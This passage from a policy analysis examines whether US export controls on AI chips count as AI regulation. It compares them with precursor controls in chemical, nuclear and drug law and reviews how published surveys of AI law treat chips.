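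The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the nuclear treaty by counting a precursor as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The convention separately lists the chemicals that companies must report. Under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the strictest list is for chemicals with little or no permitted use, including precursors for the final step of making a nerve agent. Chemicals that industry makes in large commercial quantities generally go on the least strict list.

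Thiodiglycol, for example, is on the middle list. It is used in inks and dyes, and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Under UK government guidance (2025), a site that handles more than a tonne of such a chemical must declare it, and international inspectors may visit sites that handle more than ten tonnes. The threshold in BIS's data-centre rule of November 2026 is similar, but it measures chip performance instead of weight.

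American drug law sorts inputs by how close they are to the drug. The Congressional Research Service's *Listed Chemicals and Federal Regulation of Controlled Substance Precursors* (2023) describes two kinds of treatment under the Controlled Substances Act. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can put an "immediate precursor", a chemical stepping stone to a drug, in the same schedule as the drug. It can instead designate an input as a "listed chemical", which brings lighter duties. Methamphetamine has inputs of both kinds:

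- Phenylacetone, an immediate precursor, is in Schedule II alongside methamphetamine itself, and the law treats it as a controlled substance.
- Ephedrine, which is also a medicine, is a List I chemical. Its manufacturers and distributors must register with the DEA, keep records and report suspicious orders.
- Acetone, the solvent in nail-polish remover, is a List II chemical, as are toluene and sulfuric acid in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Sellers may have to keep records of large transactions but need not register.

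### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest input to AI for governments to control, because it is detectable, excludable (its holder can withhold it) and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate its supply. They rate compute "high" on all four counts, and the other inputs they consider (data, algorithms and talent) no higher than "medium" on any. These ratings are the judgement of people who favour governing AI through compute, so each needs checking against the facts about chips.

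Large clusters are easy to detect. Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the biggest data centres cover several football fields. Smaller groups are harder to detect. At the same power per chip, the 758 H100s that reach the threshold in the November rule draw just under one megawatt, about as much as 800 American homes, and could sit in an ordinary commercial building. Sastry and colleagues also concede that finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models are in it. A government needs records from the owner to learn that.

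Chips are clearly more excludable than data and algorithms. The holder of a chip can disconnect it, and two customers can't use the same capacity at once. Anyone can copy a published paper or a leaked file for almost nothing. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Only whoever has a chip can withhold it, so an exporting government mostly loses that power when the chip is sold. According to Ansari, the chip controls rest on the assumption that officials can then verify who uses the chips and for what, detect resale through third countries, and stop barred customers from renting equivalent computing power. The 2022 and 2023 rules gave officials none of these abilities. The November rule covers some renting, but it depends on what exporters and data-centre owners know about their customers.

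Chips are also easy to count, and each has a rated speed, which is why BIS could write a rule around TPP. But TPP doesn't measure memory speed, as the H20 showed. A count of chips also measures only capacity, since the same thousand chips might spend a year training one model, serving a million users or forecasting the weather.

Compute's high rating for concentration is the easiest to defend, because chip production depends so heavily on TSMC and ASML. Sastry and colleagues warn that this concentration could decrease, partly because the controls themselves encourage building a supply chain without American inputs.

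All four properties concern how easily a government can control compute, not whether controlling it amounts to governing AI. The same properties made it possible for the Trump administration in 2025 to use its control over H20 exports partly as leverage in talks about rare-earth magnets.

### Whether chips are easier to track than nuclear material

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases a treaty proposal on the nuclear comparison. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for the most advanced models. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that failed those standards. A country could regain access by meeting the standards, whereas BIS's controls on China have offered no such route.

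Belfield, who co-wrote the paper with Sastry, argues that chips suit such a treaty better than nuclear goods do. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three, all in the United States or countries friendly to it. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start a register of chips. Chips are also hard to stockpile, because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive.

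The number of chips that a large model needs also supports Belfield's case, because smugglers would have to move far more weight in hardware for a leading AI model than in uranium for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as its benchmark for a possible bomb. Ten thousand H100s, enough to do 10²⁵ operations in about a month, fill 1,250 servers that weigh roughly 130 kilograms each, or over 160 tonnes in all.

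This argument is strongest at the point of manufacture, where a few firms know what they ship and to whom, and weaker once the chips have shipped. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that inspectors can match to a particular material. Sastry and colleagues note that chips give off none, which makes them harder to spot at borders. Inspectors would also have to track millions of chips, most of them held by private companies that rent them out, move them and replace them. Chips are therefore probably easier than nuclear material to keep from a large buyer, but harder to find after they ship.

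Belfield says there would be much less reason for the proposal if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to train across many scattered sites. Countries may also object that the agreement is a way for those that already have chips to keep others from getting them. Critics have made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and one work in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

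### Which inputs are necessary, specific and scarce

Under the definition, any input that AI needs is a precursor. Many things meet that test, and lawmakers who deal with precursors usually add other criteria. The criteria for the chemical weapons lists include how important a chemical is to production and how much of it ordinary industry makes. Under the UN's 1988 drug convention (UNODC, 1988), experts weigh an input's lawful uses and how easily people could switch to a substitute.

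These criteria suggest three tests for an AI input: whether a large model needs it, whether most of it is used for AI, and whether a buyer who is refused would struggle to get it elsewhere. Under the third test, an expensive input isn't scarce if many suppliers sell it.

| Input | Necessary for a large model | Specific to AI | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Lithography machines | Yes, to make the chips | No | Yes, especially EUV |
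| Ordinary memory chips | Yes | No | Less so |
| Electricity | Yes | No | Only in very large amounts |
| Training data | Yes | Partly | Mostly not |
| Researchers | Yes | Partly | The best ones are |

Every row passes the first test, so necessity alone can't explain why a government would pick chips. AI chips are also necessary only for large models. A spam filter or a chess program can run on a laptop, so AI chips are a precursor to only one kind of AI, though it is the kind that most worries governments. As algorithms improve, any given ability will require less compute.

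Electricity fails the second test badly, because a power company can't tell from the current what a customer is computing. It could still become hard to get for very large training runs. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses, and few places can supply that to a single site.

Ordinary memory chips go into almost every electronic device, and China has a large manufacturer of its own. High-bandwidth memory meets the second and third tests much better, which helps explain why BIS controls it separately.

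Lithography machines are the scarcest input in the table and among the least specific to AI. In the chemical analogy, they are a precursor to a precursor, because they are used to make the chips that AI needs. A government that restricts them gains strong control over the supply of AI chips, but it also restricts chips for phones and cars.

Researchers are hard to replace, but Sastry and colleagues point out that civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control them, and that there is no good way to measure talent. Citation counts, for example, can favour older researchers. Anyone can copy the public text used as training data, but owners can restrict access to private collections unless someone leaks them.

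Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that AI has no distinct hardware or software that a government could restrict without also impeding ordinary computing, so they would rate AI chips poorly on the second test. Researchers developed the underlying neural networks between the 1960s and the 1980s, and the hardware consists of familiar parts that existing controls already cover. In their view, an AI system is distinct because of the data it learned from, including personal data that armies can use for surveillance and targeting. They want export controls to focus on that data.

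They have a point about kinds of hardware, since BIS's limits cover even a gaming card, the RTX 4090. But a government can set a limit on speed even where chips don't differ in kind. Belfield, citing the estimate in his paper with Sastry, puts state-of-the-art AI chips at under 1% of high-end chips and 0.00026% of all chips, or about one in 385,000. A rule at that level leaves nearly all phones, laptops and office servers unaffected. The objection will become stronger if ordinary chips catch up with a fixed limit, which is one reason Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the limits every year. It is already strong against the controls on lithography machines. The controls on data that Khlaaf and colleagues propose would target something closer to what makes a model dangerous, but customs officers can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than a copied file.

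### How one word supports both conclusions

One argument for leaving chip controls out of AI regulation is that a precursor is not the product, just as a shop that sells acetone isn't selling drugs. The counterargument is that governments often regulate a product through its precursors. For example, an inspector who visits a plant that makes thiodiglycol, a chemical weapons precursor, is enforcing the ban on chemical weapons even if the plant's entire supply is going to an ink factory.

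Drug law shows how a rule on chips could be part of AI law even though a chip isn't AI. An AI chip would have trouble qualifying as an immediate precursor, because a chip can't be processed into a model. It is closer to a List I chemical, which is important to making a drug but also has lawful uses. Congress put those chemicals in the Controlled Substances Act without making them controlled substances.

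Chip controls differ, however, from the controls on inputs in nuclear, chemical and drug law, which support a rule on the product, usually in the same treaty or statute. The DEA can put phenylacetone in Schedule II because methamphetamine is already a controlled substance. The Export Control Reform Act, which authorises the chip controls, sets no safety standard for an American company that trains a model in the United States. Belfield's treaty would add a rule on AI itself. So would "Chips for Peace", a proposal in Hatz's review that combines domestic safety rules and shared benefits from AI with chip restrictions on countries that don't join.

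Chip controls also give less weight to purpose than controls on chemical precursors do. A chemical company may keep its precursors if it uses them peacefully, but until January 2026 a Chinese hospital that wanted a thousand H100s faced a presumption of denial even if they were for cancer research. BIS has since given purpose somewhat more weight by reviewing licence applications for some chips case by case and exempting recommender systems in the data-centre rule.

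## How published surveys of AI regulation treat chip controls

Most surveys of "AI regulation" from 2024 to 2026 leave out chip controls, while several surveys of "AI governance" include them. Very few explain the choice. These choices show how specialists use the term "AI regulation", though they don't settle what AI regulation is, and they change how heavily regulated the United States appears to be.

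### Chip measures in the AGORA archive

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, has the most detailed inclusion criteria. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory runs it with researchers at Purdue. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive includes documents that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. The Observatory aims to collect every such federal law and regulation since 2020, whether enacted or proposed.

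The word "directly" mainly excludes general laws that happen to affect AI, which the Observatory calls "a potentially unbounded set". For example, the Observatory includes agency guidance that applies the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to discriminatory AI, but not the Act itself. Similarly, it would exclude the Export Control Reform Act, which covers goods of every kind, but could include a BIS rule that applies that Act to AI chips, if a rule about AI chips counts as a rule about AI.

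*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) explains how screeners interpret "substantively". Screeners ignore mentions of AI in passages without legal effect, such as the findings at the start of a bill or the explanatory text accompanying a new regulation. But a document doesn't have to contain the words "artificial intelligence" if it deals with a related concept, such as machine learning or algorithmic decisions.

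These two instructions conflict for chip controls. The title of the October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), refers to advanced computing items, supercomputers and semiconductors. Entry 3A090 identifies chips by their speed and density. Most of what BIS wrote about AI is in the explanatory text, which screeners are supposed to ignore. But BIS set the limits to cover the chips that train large models, so a screener could reasonably treat the limits as a related concept.

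In practice, AGORA includes chip measures. Its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* covers the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025. The entry is marked as defunct but is also an Editors' Pick, a label for documents that the team finds especially important or interesting. This is weak evidence that chip controls qualify on their own, because the scheme also controlled the weights of the most advanced models and would qualify for that reason alone.

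AGORA's entry for the *Chip Security Act 2025* is a better test. The bill, introduced in May 2025, would bar companies from exporting an AI chip without a mechanism for verifying its location. Companies with export licences would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. The bill mentions AI only in its "Sense of Congress" section, which has no legal force. The other sections cover integrated circuits and computers, identified by 3A090 and other control-list entries. AGORA's own summary of the bill doesn't mention AI.

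The instruction about passages without legal effect should have kept the bill out of the archive. A screener probably included it after deciding that a bill about AI chips deals with AI, whatever words it uses. By that standard, the October 2022 and October 2023 rules belong there too, because they created and revised the entry the bill relies on.

This is one screener's judgement, though, and may not reflect a settled policy. Arnold and colleagues say that one person decides whether to admit each document and is encouraged to consult the team in difficult cases. They tested how consistently annotators label admitted documents by giving 21 of them to two separate pairs of people. Agreement was generally substantial, but the test didn't cover decisions about admission.

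Other researchers inherit these decisions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify about 1,000 AGORA documents, and *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) builds on the results. The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on how well it covers each of 24 kinds of AI risk and 14 economic sectors. A good score requires several sentences of specific governance measures.

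The Chip Security Act describes almost no risks from AI models, so it should score near the bottom in most of the 24 risk categories. A chip bill can therefore increase the number of AI documents while adding very little to the measured coverage of AI risks. The scores are also rough, since the MIT group warns that its language model tended to credit documents with covering a risk when they only used governance language. The group also warns that most of the documents are American, federal and proposed, so they don't represent AI governance worldwide.

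### Comparisons that use compute but leave out chips

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), by Sacha Alanoca and colleagues, is about the meaning of "AI regulation". They object that governments use the term for both voluntary guidance and enforceable law, which can lead people to believe they are better protected than they are. The paper therefore compares only legally binding frameworks, and it describes a regulation as a specific, enforceable rule that a government agency creates to implement a law.

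The BIS chip rules fit this description well because an agency writes them under the Export Control Reform Act and companies that break them face penalties. Yet the American entry in the comparison is Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Alanoca and colleagues concede that it is "not a traditional regulatory document", but they include it mostly because it required developers to report the computing power they used to train their largest models.

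The paper includes the American entry because of a duty that concerns compute. BIS had rewritten its export limits on chips in the same month, and the paper's selection criteria don't explain why it left out that rule.

The three criteria are the significance and maturity of the framework, diversity of approach, and global influence. The chip rules would have done well on the first and third, since they had been in force since 2022 and affected companies on several continents. Of the five instruments compared, Canada's and Brazil's were only bills. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the Canadian bill appeared to be permanently stalled by the time the paper came out. Only the EU's AI Act and China's interim measures on generative AI still had legal force.

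The paper's focus on public protection may explain the choice. Its eleven points of comparison include liability for harm and whether civil society had a say in drafting the law, and the executive order is more relevant to such questions than a limit on chip speed. But this focus does not imply that chips fall outside AI regulation, and Alanoca has since argued that chip controls are a form of it.

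Convergence Analysis (2024), a group that studies risks from advanced AI, surveyed regulation in the US, the EU and China as of May 2024. It chose these three partly because they have jurisdiction over nearly all leading AI labs "and AI infrastructure". Its chapters, however, cover models and their uses rather than infrastructure, with topics such as model registries, incident reporting and discrimination.

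*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) also uses training compute to set its scope. It covers jurisdictions with no frontier developer, meaning no company that has trained a model at the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's SB 53. France and Canada are included because the models of their leading developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, are estimated to fall below that threshold.

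Schwab and colleagues then set aside policies on access to compute, together with skills and industrial strategy, because their paper covers "the risk-mitigation half only". This is the closest any survey discussed here comes to stating a reason for leaving compute out. The governments in this study mostly use compute policy to get more chips, which the paper treats as a way to share in the benefits of AI. That reason doesn't carry over easily to the American controls, which BIS has justified by the harm a buyer could do with the chips. The study excludes the United States anyway because it has several frontier developers.

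All three surveys treat compute or infrastructure as a sign of which governments or laws matter most for AI. Doing so doesn't require counting chip controls as AI regulation, but it is odd that none of the surveys examines the rules that limit who can buy the chips, or explains the omission.

None of these surveys lists among its criteria that chips should be excluded because they are a precursor to AI. The compilers may have had that reason without stating it, but they may equally have regarded export controls as trade or security law, or started from documents with "AI" in the title.

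### Trade databases, trackers and governance surveys

The database Digital Policy Alert classifies chip exports as trade. Its entry *GAIN AI Act of 2025* records a bill introduced in the House in October 2025 that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Although the bill has "Artificial Intelligence" in its full name, the database lists its policy area as international trade, its instrument as an export licensing requirement and the regulated activity as semiconductors. Someone looking for the bill in the database would have to think of checking under trade.

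Other trackers may omit chip rules for reasons unrelated to chips. Schwab and colleagues note that a widely cited measure from the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report, counts AI-related bills that G20 countries have passed. A strict count of bills would omit BIS's chip controls because they are agency rules. It would also omit China's interim measures on generative AI, which clearly regulate AI models, because government agencies issued them.

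The OECD has a tracker with 89 country profiles, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) runs another. Schwab and colleagues describe both as inventories. They list a country's instruments and the status of each, but often leave out what an instrument requires and who must comply. Arnold and colleagues had already criticized the earlier trackers in 2024, including these two, because they tend not to publish their criteria for including a document. Without the criteria, readers can't tell whether an omission is deliberate, an oversight or a gap in the data.

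Surveys of AI governance are much more likely to discuss chips. *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes China's efforts to build up critical parts of the AI supply chain at home. Its account of India covers self-regulation and voluntary disclosure by AI companies, as well as semiconductor policy, data centre incentives and compute subsidies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, calls compute "a key lever for AI governance", for reasons similar to those Sastry and colleagues give.

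*The AI regulator's toolbox*, a list of practices that governments could adopt, specifically names export bans. It puts them under compute governance, alongside customer checks by cloud companies and safeguards built into the hardware.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) use software to score each policy on how strongly it emphasises five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. This avoids having to sort policies into AI and non-AI. They want legislators to see quickly whether a bill emphasises, say, consumer protection or export controls. A chip bill could score high on national security and low on civil rights, and still be in the same collection as a bill on biased hiring software.

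These works are good evidence that chip controls belong to AI governance, but this doesn't establish that they are AI regulation, because governance includes plenty that isn't regulation. Takshashila's survey, for example, also covers compute subsidies, which don't oblige anyone to do anything. Carvão and colleagues distinguish policies that restrict activities, which they say is what people usually mean by regulation, from policies that enable them. Chip controls clearly restrict activities, but it is an open question whether they restrict AI or only trade in hardware.

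### How the United States ranks with and without chips

Alanoca and colleagues rate each jurisdiction on the maturity of its digital law. They place the EU and China at the top, Brazil and Canada in the middle, and the United States at the bottom because it has no comprehensive federal rules for emerging technologies. The rating also depends on data protection and rules for online content, so counting chip controls might not raise the US rating much.

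To isolate the effect, the table starts with the AI measures that Alanoca and colleagues name and keeps only those that were binding on companies and in force in February 2025, just after Trump revoked the executive order. The last column adds three major BIS chip rules, from October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, that companies had to follow by then. It leaves out the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, because companies didn't have to comply with most of it until that May.

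| Jurisdiction | AI measures in force | With the US chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 3 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |
| United States (federal) | 0 | 3 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 |

China's three measures cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media such as deepfakes, and generative AI. The EU's single measure is the AI Act. Counting chip controls moves the United States from joint last place with Canada and Brazil to joint first place with China.

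The three BIS rules could also count as one measure, since each amended the same body of regulations. With one measure, the United States would rise from last place to a tie with the EU for second, a smaller improvement than if the rules were counted separately.

The zero in the table is slightly too low, because some narrow federal measures existed. In February 2024, for example, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that automated calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent. A comparison with more countries would also have to treat foreign chip rules the same way, so it would credit the Netherlands and Japan for requiring licences to export chipmaking machines.

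A bigger problem is that a count of documents gives each one the same weight. The AI Act has 113 articles on subjects ranging from banned practices to general-purpose models, but it counts as one document. Extending the count to the end of 2026 makes this worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on the H200 in a January 2026 rule, then issued another restrictive rule, on remote access, in November. A simple count would treat both as additional regulation.

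The United States would look stricter on several of the points that Alanoca and colleagues compare if the BIS chip rules replaced the executive order as the American entry. The rules are in force, and an existing agency enforces them. A wilful violation can bring a large fine and up to 20 years in prison. The rules are also preventive, since a seller needs a licence before it ships the chips.

In other respects the United States would look worse. BIS issued the rules as interim final rules, adopting them before it asked for public comments, so civil society had little say in the original text. The rules also give a person no remedy if an AI system denies them a job or a loan. The executive order at least directed federal agencies to work on such discrimination.

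The ranking changes again if the test is whether a government requires AI developers in its own territory to address the risks of their models. In February 2025, China and the EU had enacted such rules, and the US federal government had not. Counting the chip rules does not change this result, because they placed no duties on a developer in Texas that bought its chips in the United States. California's SB 53 has placed duties on the largest developers since January 2026, so a survey that includes state law would now include a US rule on models whether or not it counts chip controls.

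## Arguments for leaving chips out of AI regulation, and the replies

Most surveys that omit chip controls give no argument for leaving them out. The case for omitting them rests on six claims. If true, some of these would show that chip controls aren't AI regulation. Others would show only that it's better to study the controls separately from rules on models.

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Schuett (2019) defines regulation as all binding legal rules that aim to change people's behaviour for some purpose in the public interest. AI regulations are those with AI-specific aims, such as reducing risks particular to AI. Under this definition, a rule can count as AI regulation without mentioning AI, binding a developer or coming from an agency. Schuett also separates a law's material scope (what it covers) from its personal scope (whom it binds), and from where and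 when it applies. The definition is older than the first chip rule, so Schuett didn't design it to include or exclude chips. A narrower definition could require a rule to govern AI systems directly.

### A chip is a good, not an AI system

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. An H100 chip being shipped abroad doesn't do this, so export controls on it look like regulation of hardware rather than AI.

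Counting only rules on complete AI systems would also exclude rules that are widely counted as AI regulation. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, AI models "do not constitute AI systems on their own", because they need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. Yet the Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. This test would exclude those duties, along with much of California's SB 53.

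A defender of the claim could answer that a model's weights largely determine what the finished system does, while the same H100 will run any model that fits on it. This difference suggests a better version of the claim, which is that AI regulation governs the things that shape an AI system's behaviour. A chip affects how large a model can be and how fast it runs, but not whether the model will help someone write a computer virus.

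Schuett argues that lawmakers shouldn't use the term "AI" to set a law's material scope. A legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practical to apply and able to survive technical change. Existing definitions of AI do badly on most of these criteria. They are vague, and they cover harmless systems such as game-playing programs. Schuett would rather lawmakers name the causes of the risk they care about, which might be a technical approach (such as reinforcement learning), an application (facial recognition) or a capability (moving objects in the physical world). After the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, Schuett revised the paper and called the term AI an "empty shell" in that draft, because the annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses determined what the law would cover.

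If that is right, the absence of the words "artificial intelligence" from entry 3A090 proves little. Hardware isn't one of Schuett's three categories, but the same requirements can be applied to the entry's limit on total processing performance. The limit is precise, and a seller can check a chip against it in a minute. But it covers too much, including a gaming card and chips for a hospital's cancer research. It also covers too little, because it doesn't account for fast memory like the H20's. And as chips get faster, it becomes outdated unless BIS changes it. Definitions of AI have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Schuett rates them as flexible, and the main complaint is that nobody can tell exactly what they cover.

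American officials do sometimes label hardware as AI. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* points out that the January 2026 rule on the H200 calls the chips it covers "AI commodities". The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order against state AI laws, directed advisers to draft legislation overriding many of those laws but to spare certain kinds of "State AI laws", including those on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". The order's wording therefore treats a state law about data centres as a possible AI law. These labels are weak evidence, though, because the term "AI" can be as empty in a chip rule as it can be in the AI Act.

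Export law also covers more than physical goods. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces its spread from chips to weights to models, up to the June 2026 letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. A rule can therefore be both an export control and AI regulation, though this doesn't settle whether a rule on chips alone is a rule on AI.

### The duty falls on sellers

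Chip controls bind exporters and, since November 2026, some data-centre owners, but they do not bind developers as such. Anyone who thinks of AI regulation as law for AI developers will therefore find it odd to include chip controls.

In climate policy, the point of regulation is the place in a supply chain where a government applies a rule. *Scope of a Greenhouse Gas Cap-and-Trade Program* (2008), a brief from the American climate think tank C2ES, explains that a carbon market can require companies to hold emission permits upstream, where fuel enters the economy, downstream, where it is burned, or somewhere in between. Staff at the California Air Resources Board treated the point of regulation as part of a programme's scope, alongside the gases and sources it covers. California later required fuel suppliers to surrender permits for the petrol that drivers burn. This can reasonably be described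 as regulating car emissions, even though the rule applies to fuel suppliers.

Alanoca and Lévesque (2025), in *Don’t be fooled. The US is regulating AI*, published in The Guardian, make a similar argument about AI without using the term. Alanoca's own comparison of AI laws earlier that year had left out the chip rules. The two researchers describe AI as a stack, with chips and data centres at the bottom and applications such as chatbots at the top, and argue that governments regulate different layers. They say the US government leaves most applications alone and intervenes in what they call the building blocks. They summarise American policy as "light touch at the surface, iron grip at the core". They count the chip controls, and the Biden administration's short-lived controls on model weights, as AI regulations that few people notice because their titles are so dull.

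It is also more practical to put the duty on sellers, because ordinary enforcement needs a defendant whom a court can reach. BIS can fine an American exporter, but it would have a hard time collecting from a developer in Shanghai. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and urges lawmakers to pick the stage that suits the harm. It concludes that rules on chips and cloud computing become more valuable when developers are out of reach, because those rules apply to a few companies that are within reach.

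Rules on AI models don't bind only developers either. Article 2 of the EU AI Act also covers importers, distributors, companies that use AI systems, and manufacturers that sell an AI system with their own product. In Schuett's terms, the complaint about sellers concerns personal scope, or whom a law binds. The dispute about chips concerns material scope, or what the law regulates, and a law that binds sellers can still be about what their customers do.

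The comparison with carbon is limited, however, because there is no fixed conversion between operations on a chip and harm to people. Burning a tonne of carbon always produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because of the weights of the atoms involved, so a government that counts the carbon in fuel knows almost exactly how much carbon dioxide the fuel will emit.

Regulating upstream also changes people's incentives. *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy* (Mansur 2010) argues that regulating the emitter generally gives polluters more ways to cut pollution, and so costs less, unless transaction costs or leakage to unregulated places cancel the savings. A power station that must hold permits for its own emissions can save money by capturing carbon dioxide at the chimney. If the rule only raises the price of its coal, it can save money by burning less coal, but not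 by capturing carbon dioxide unless the government adds a credit for that. Chip controls have the same gap, since careful testing doesn't help a Chinese developer get H100s.

The most important difference is that California's permits cover fuel for every driver in the state, while chip controls cover only exports. Suppose a country required permits for coal exports but let its own power stations burn as much coal as they liked. One might call that climate policy, but hardly anyone would cite it to show that the country regulates its own emissions. The claim that the US regulates AI is ambiguous in the same way. Alanoca and Lévesque are right that a duty on sellers can regulate what happens further along the chain, but the American controls do this only for foreign buyers and users, so they aren't an upstream version of a safety law for American developers.

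### The aim is advantage over a rival

Another argument is that AI regulation protects people from harm, while chip controls protect America's lead over China. Plenty of evidence supports the part about China. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute-based governance so far as a way of keeping AI capabilities from America's adversaries. None of its American examples involves protecting the public from models built in the United States. BIS's stated reason for relaxing the H200 policy in January 2026 was closer to industrial policy than to safety.

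In The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025), Flatley counts the controls as AI regulation but still observes that the European approach, unlike the American one, targets no particular country and sorts AI by risk. The AI Diffusion Rule, the American rule under discussion, sorted buyers by location.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that the broadest civil AI laws have specific exemptions for military uses, and that work on rules for military AI is largely separate from the debate about civil regulation. The EU AI Act, for instance, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. So a writer could reasonably use "AI regulation" to mean only civil rules, and class chip controls as arms control.

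That boundary is hard to maintain. The Atlantic Council itself calls the exemptions porous, since civilians and soldiers use the same technology. It is just as hard to separate seeking an advantage from protecting people. BIS justified the 2022 rule partly by citing weapons of mass destruction and surveillance that abuses human rights, both of which harm people. On Alanoca and Lévesque's account, security can itself be a purpose of AI regulation. They describe a first wave of AI rules, such as the EU's, that addressed discrimination and surveillance, followed by an American and Chinese wave that addressed national security. They expect a third wave to combine the two, and say their research finds that this works better than handling the concerns separately.

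Schuett's definition leads to a similar answer. National security counts as a public interest, but the aim must also be specific to AI. The data-centre rule of November 2026 meets this requirement fairly clearly, because its stated target is the training of advanced models. The rule of October 2022 is a closer call, because BIS presented it as a rule about weapons, supercomputers and chipmaking as well as AI.

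If rules meant to gain an advantage over other countries didn't count as AI regulation, some rules that look like ordinary AI law wouldn't count either. In its order proposing a national framework for AI, the White House gives its policy as "to sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance". Under the order, the framework would also protect children and copyright, so its aims are mixed. But a federal law on AI models passed under that policy would plainly be AI regulation, whatever effect Congress hoped it would have on China.

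Export controls can also serve safety. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide system of chip export controls in which an international body would set the terms and national agencies would issue the licences. The agencies would consider the chip's specifications, the buyer, the intended use and the number of chips requested, and could limit how many chips one buyer may own. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour this system because controls at the border can stop a dangerous build-up of computing power before it happens. An exporter's paperwork would look much like what BIS already requires. It would be odd to call one system AI regulation and the other trade policy solely because their stated purposes differ.

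Purpose is an unreliable basis for classifying laws. The government's reasoning about the H20 changed between April and August 2025 while entry 3A090 stayed the same, so anyone who classifies by purpose has to decide whether the control stopped being AI regulation when the reasoning changed. This problem applies equally to people who use purpose to exclude chip controls and people who use Schuett's definition to include them.

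The argument from purpose is partly right, because studying the export controls will not teach someone how American law protects people from AI in general.

### Chip controls leave the model alone

A chip licence sets no safety standard for the models a buyer trains, and of the arguments for leaving chips out of AI regulation, this is the hardest to answer.

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules get blunter the further upstream they apply, because the regulator knows less about how the regulated thing will be used. Limits on advanced chips hold back medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development. They cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that even a model is the wrong place to look for safety, since the same output can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another. A model that can write a phishing email can also write an honest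 advertisement. By this reasoning, rules on chips are even further removed from the harm than rules on models.

The claim was close to true in 2022, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since attached more conditions that depend on models. In May 2025, on the day it announced it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. In it, BIS warned that using advanced chips to train AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other embargoed countries. According to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, exporting chips may require a licence when the exporter has "knowledge" that the resulting model will serve such a purpose.

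Suppose that in mid-2025 an American company planned to ship H100s to a data centre in Singapore, where the chips themselves didn't require an export licence. If the company knew that a Chinese tenant would use them to train a model for military intelligence, it might still need one. If the tenant was training a model to translate novels, that use would add no licence requirement. The chips, the data centre and the tenant's nationality are the same in both cases, so the exporter's duty depends on what the model is for.

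At least one policy database reflects the change. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security released Policy Statement clarifying export controls* still files the statement under international trade, but it lists "ML and AI development" ahead of semiconductors among the regulated activities. The same database had listed only semiconductors for the GAIN AI Act. Later BIS rules go further in this direction. The H200 licence conditions cover who may receive a model's weights, and the data-centre rule exempts recommender systems.

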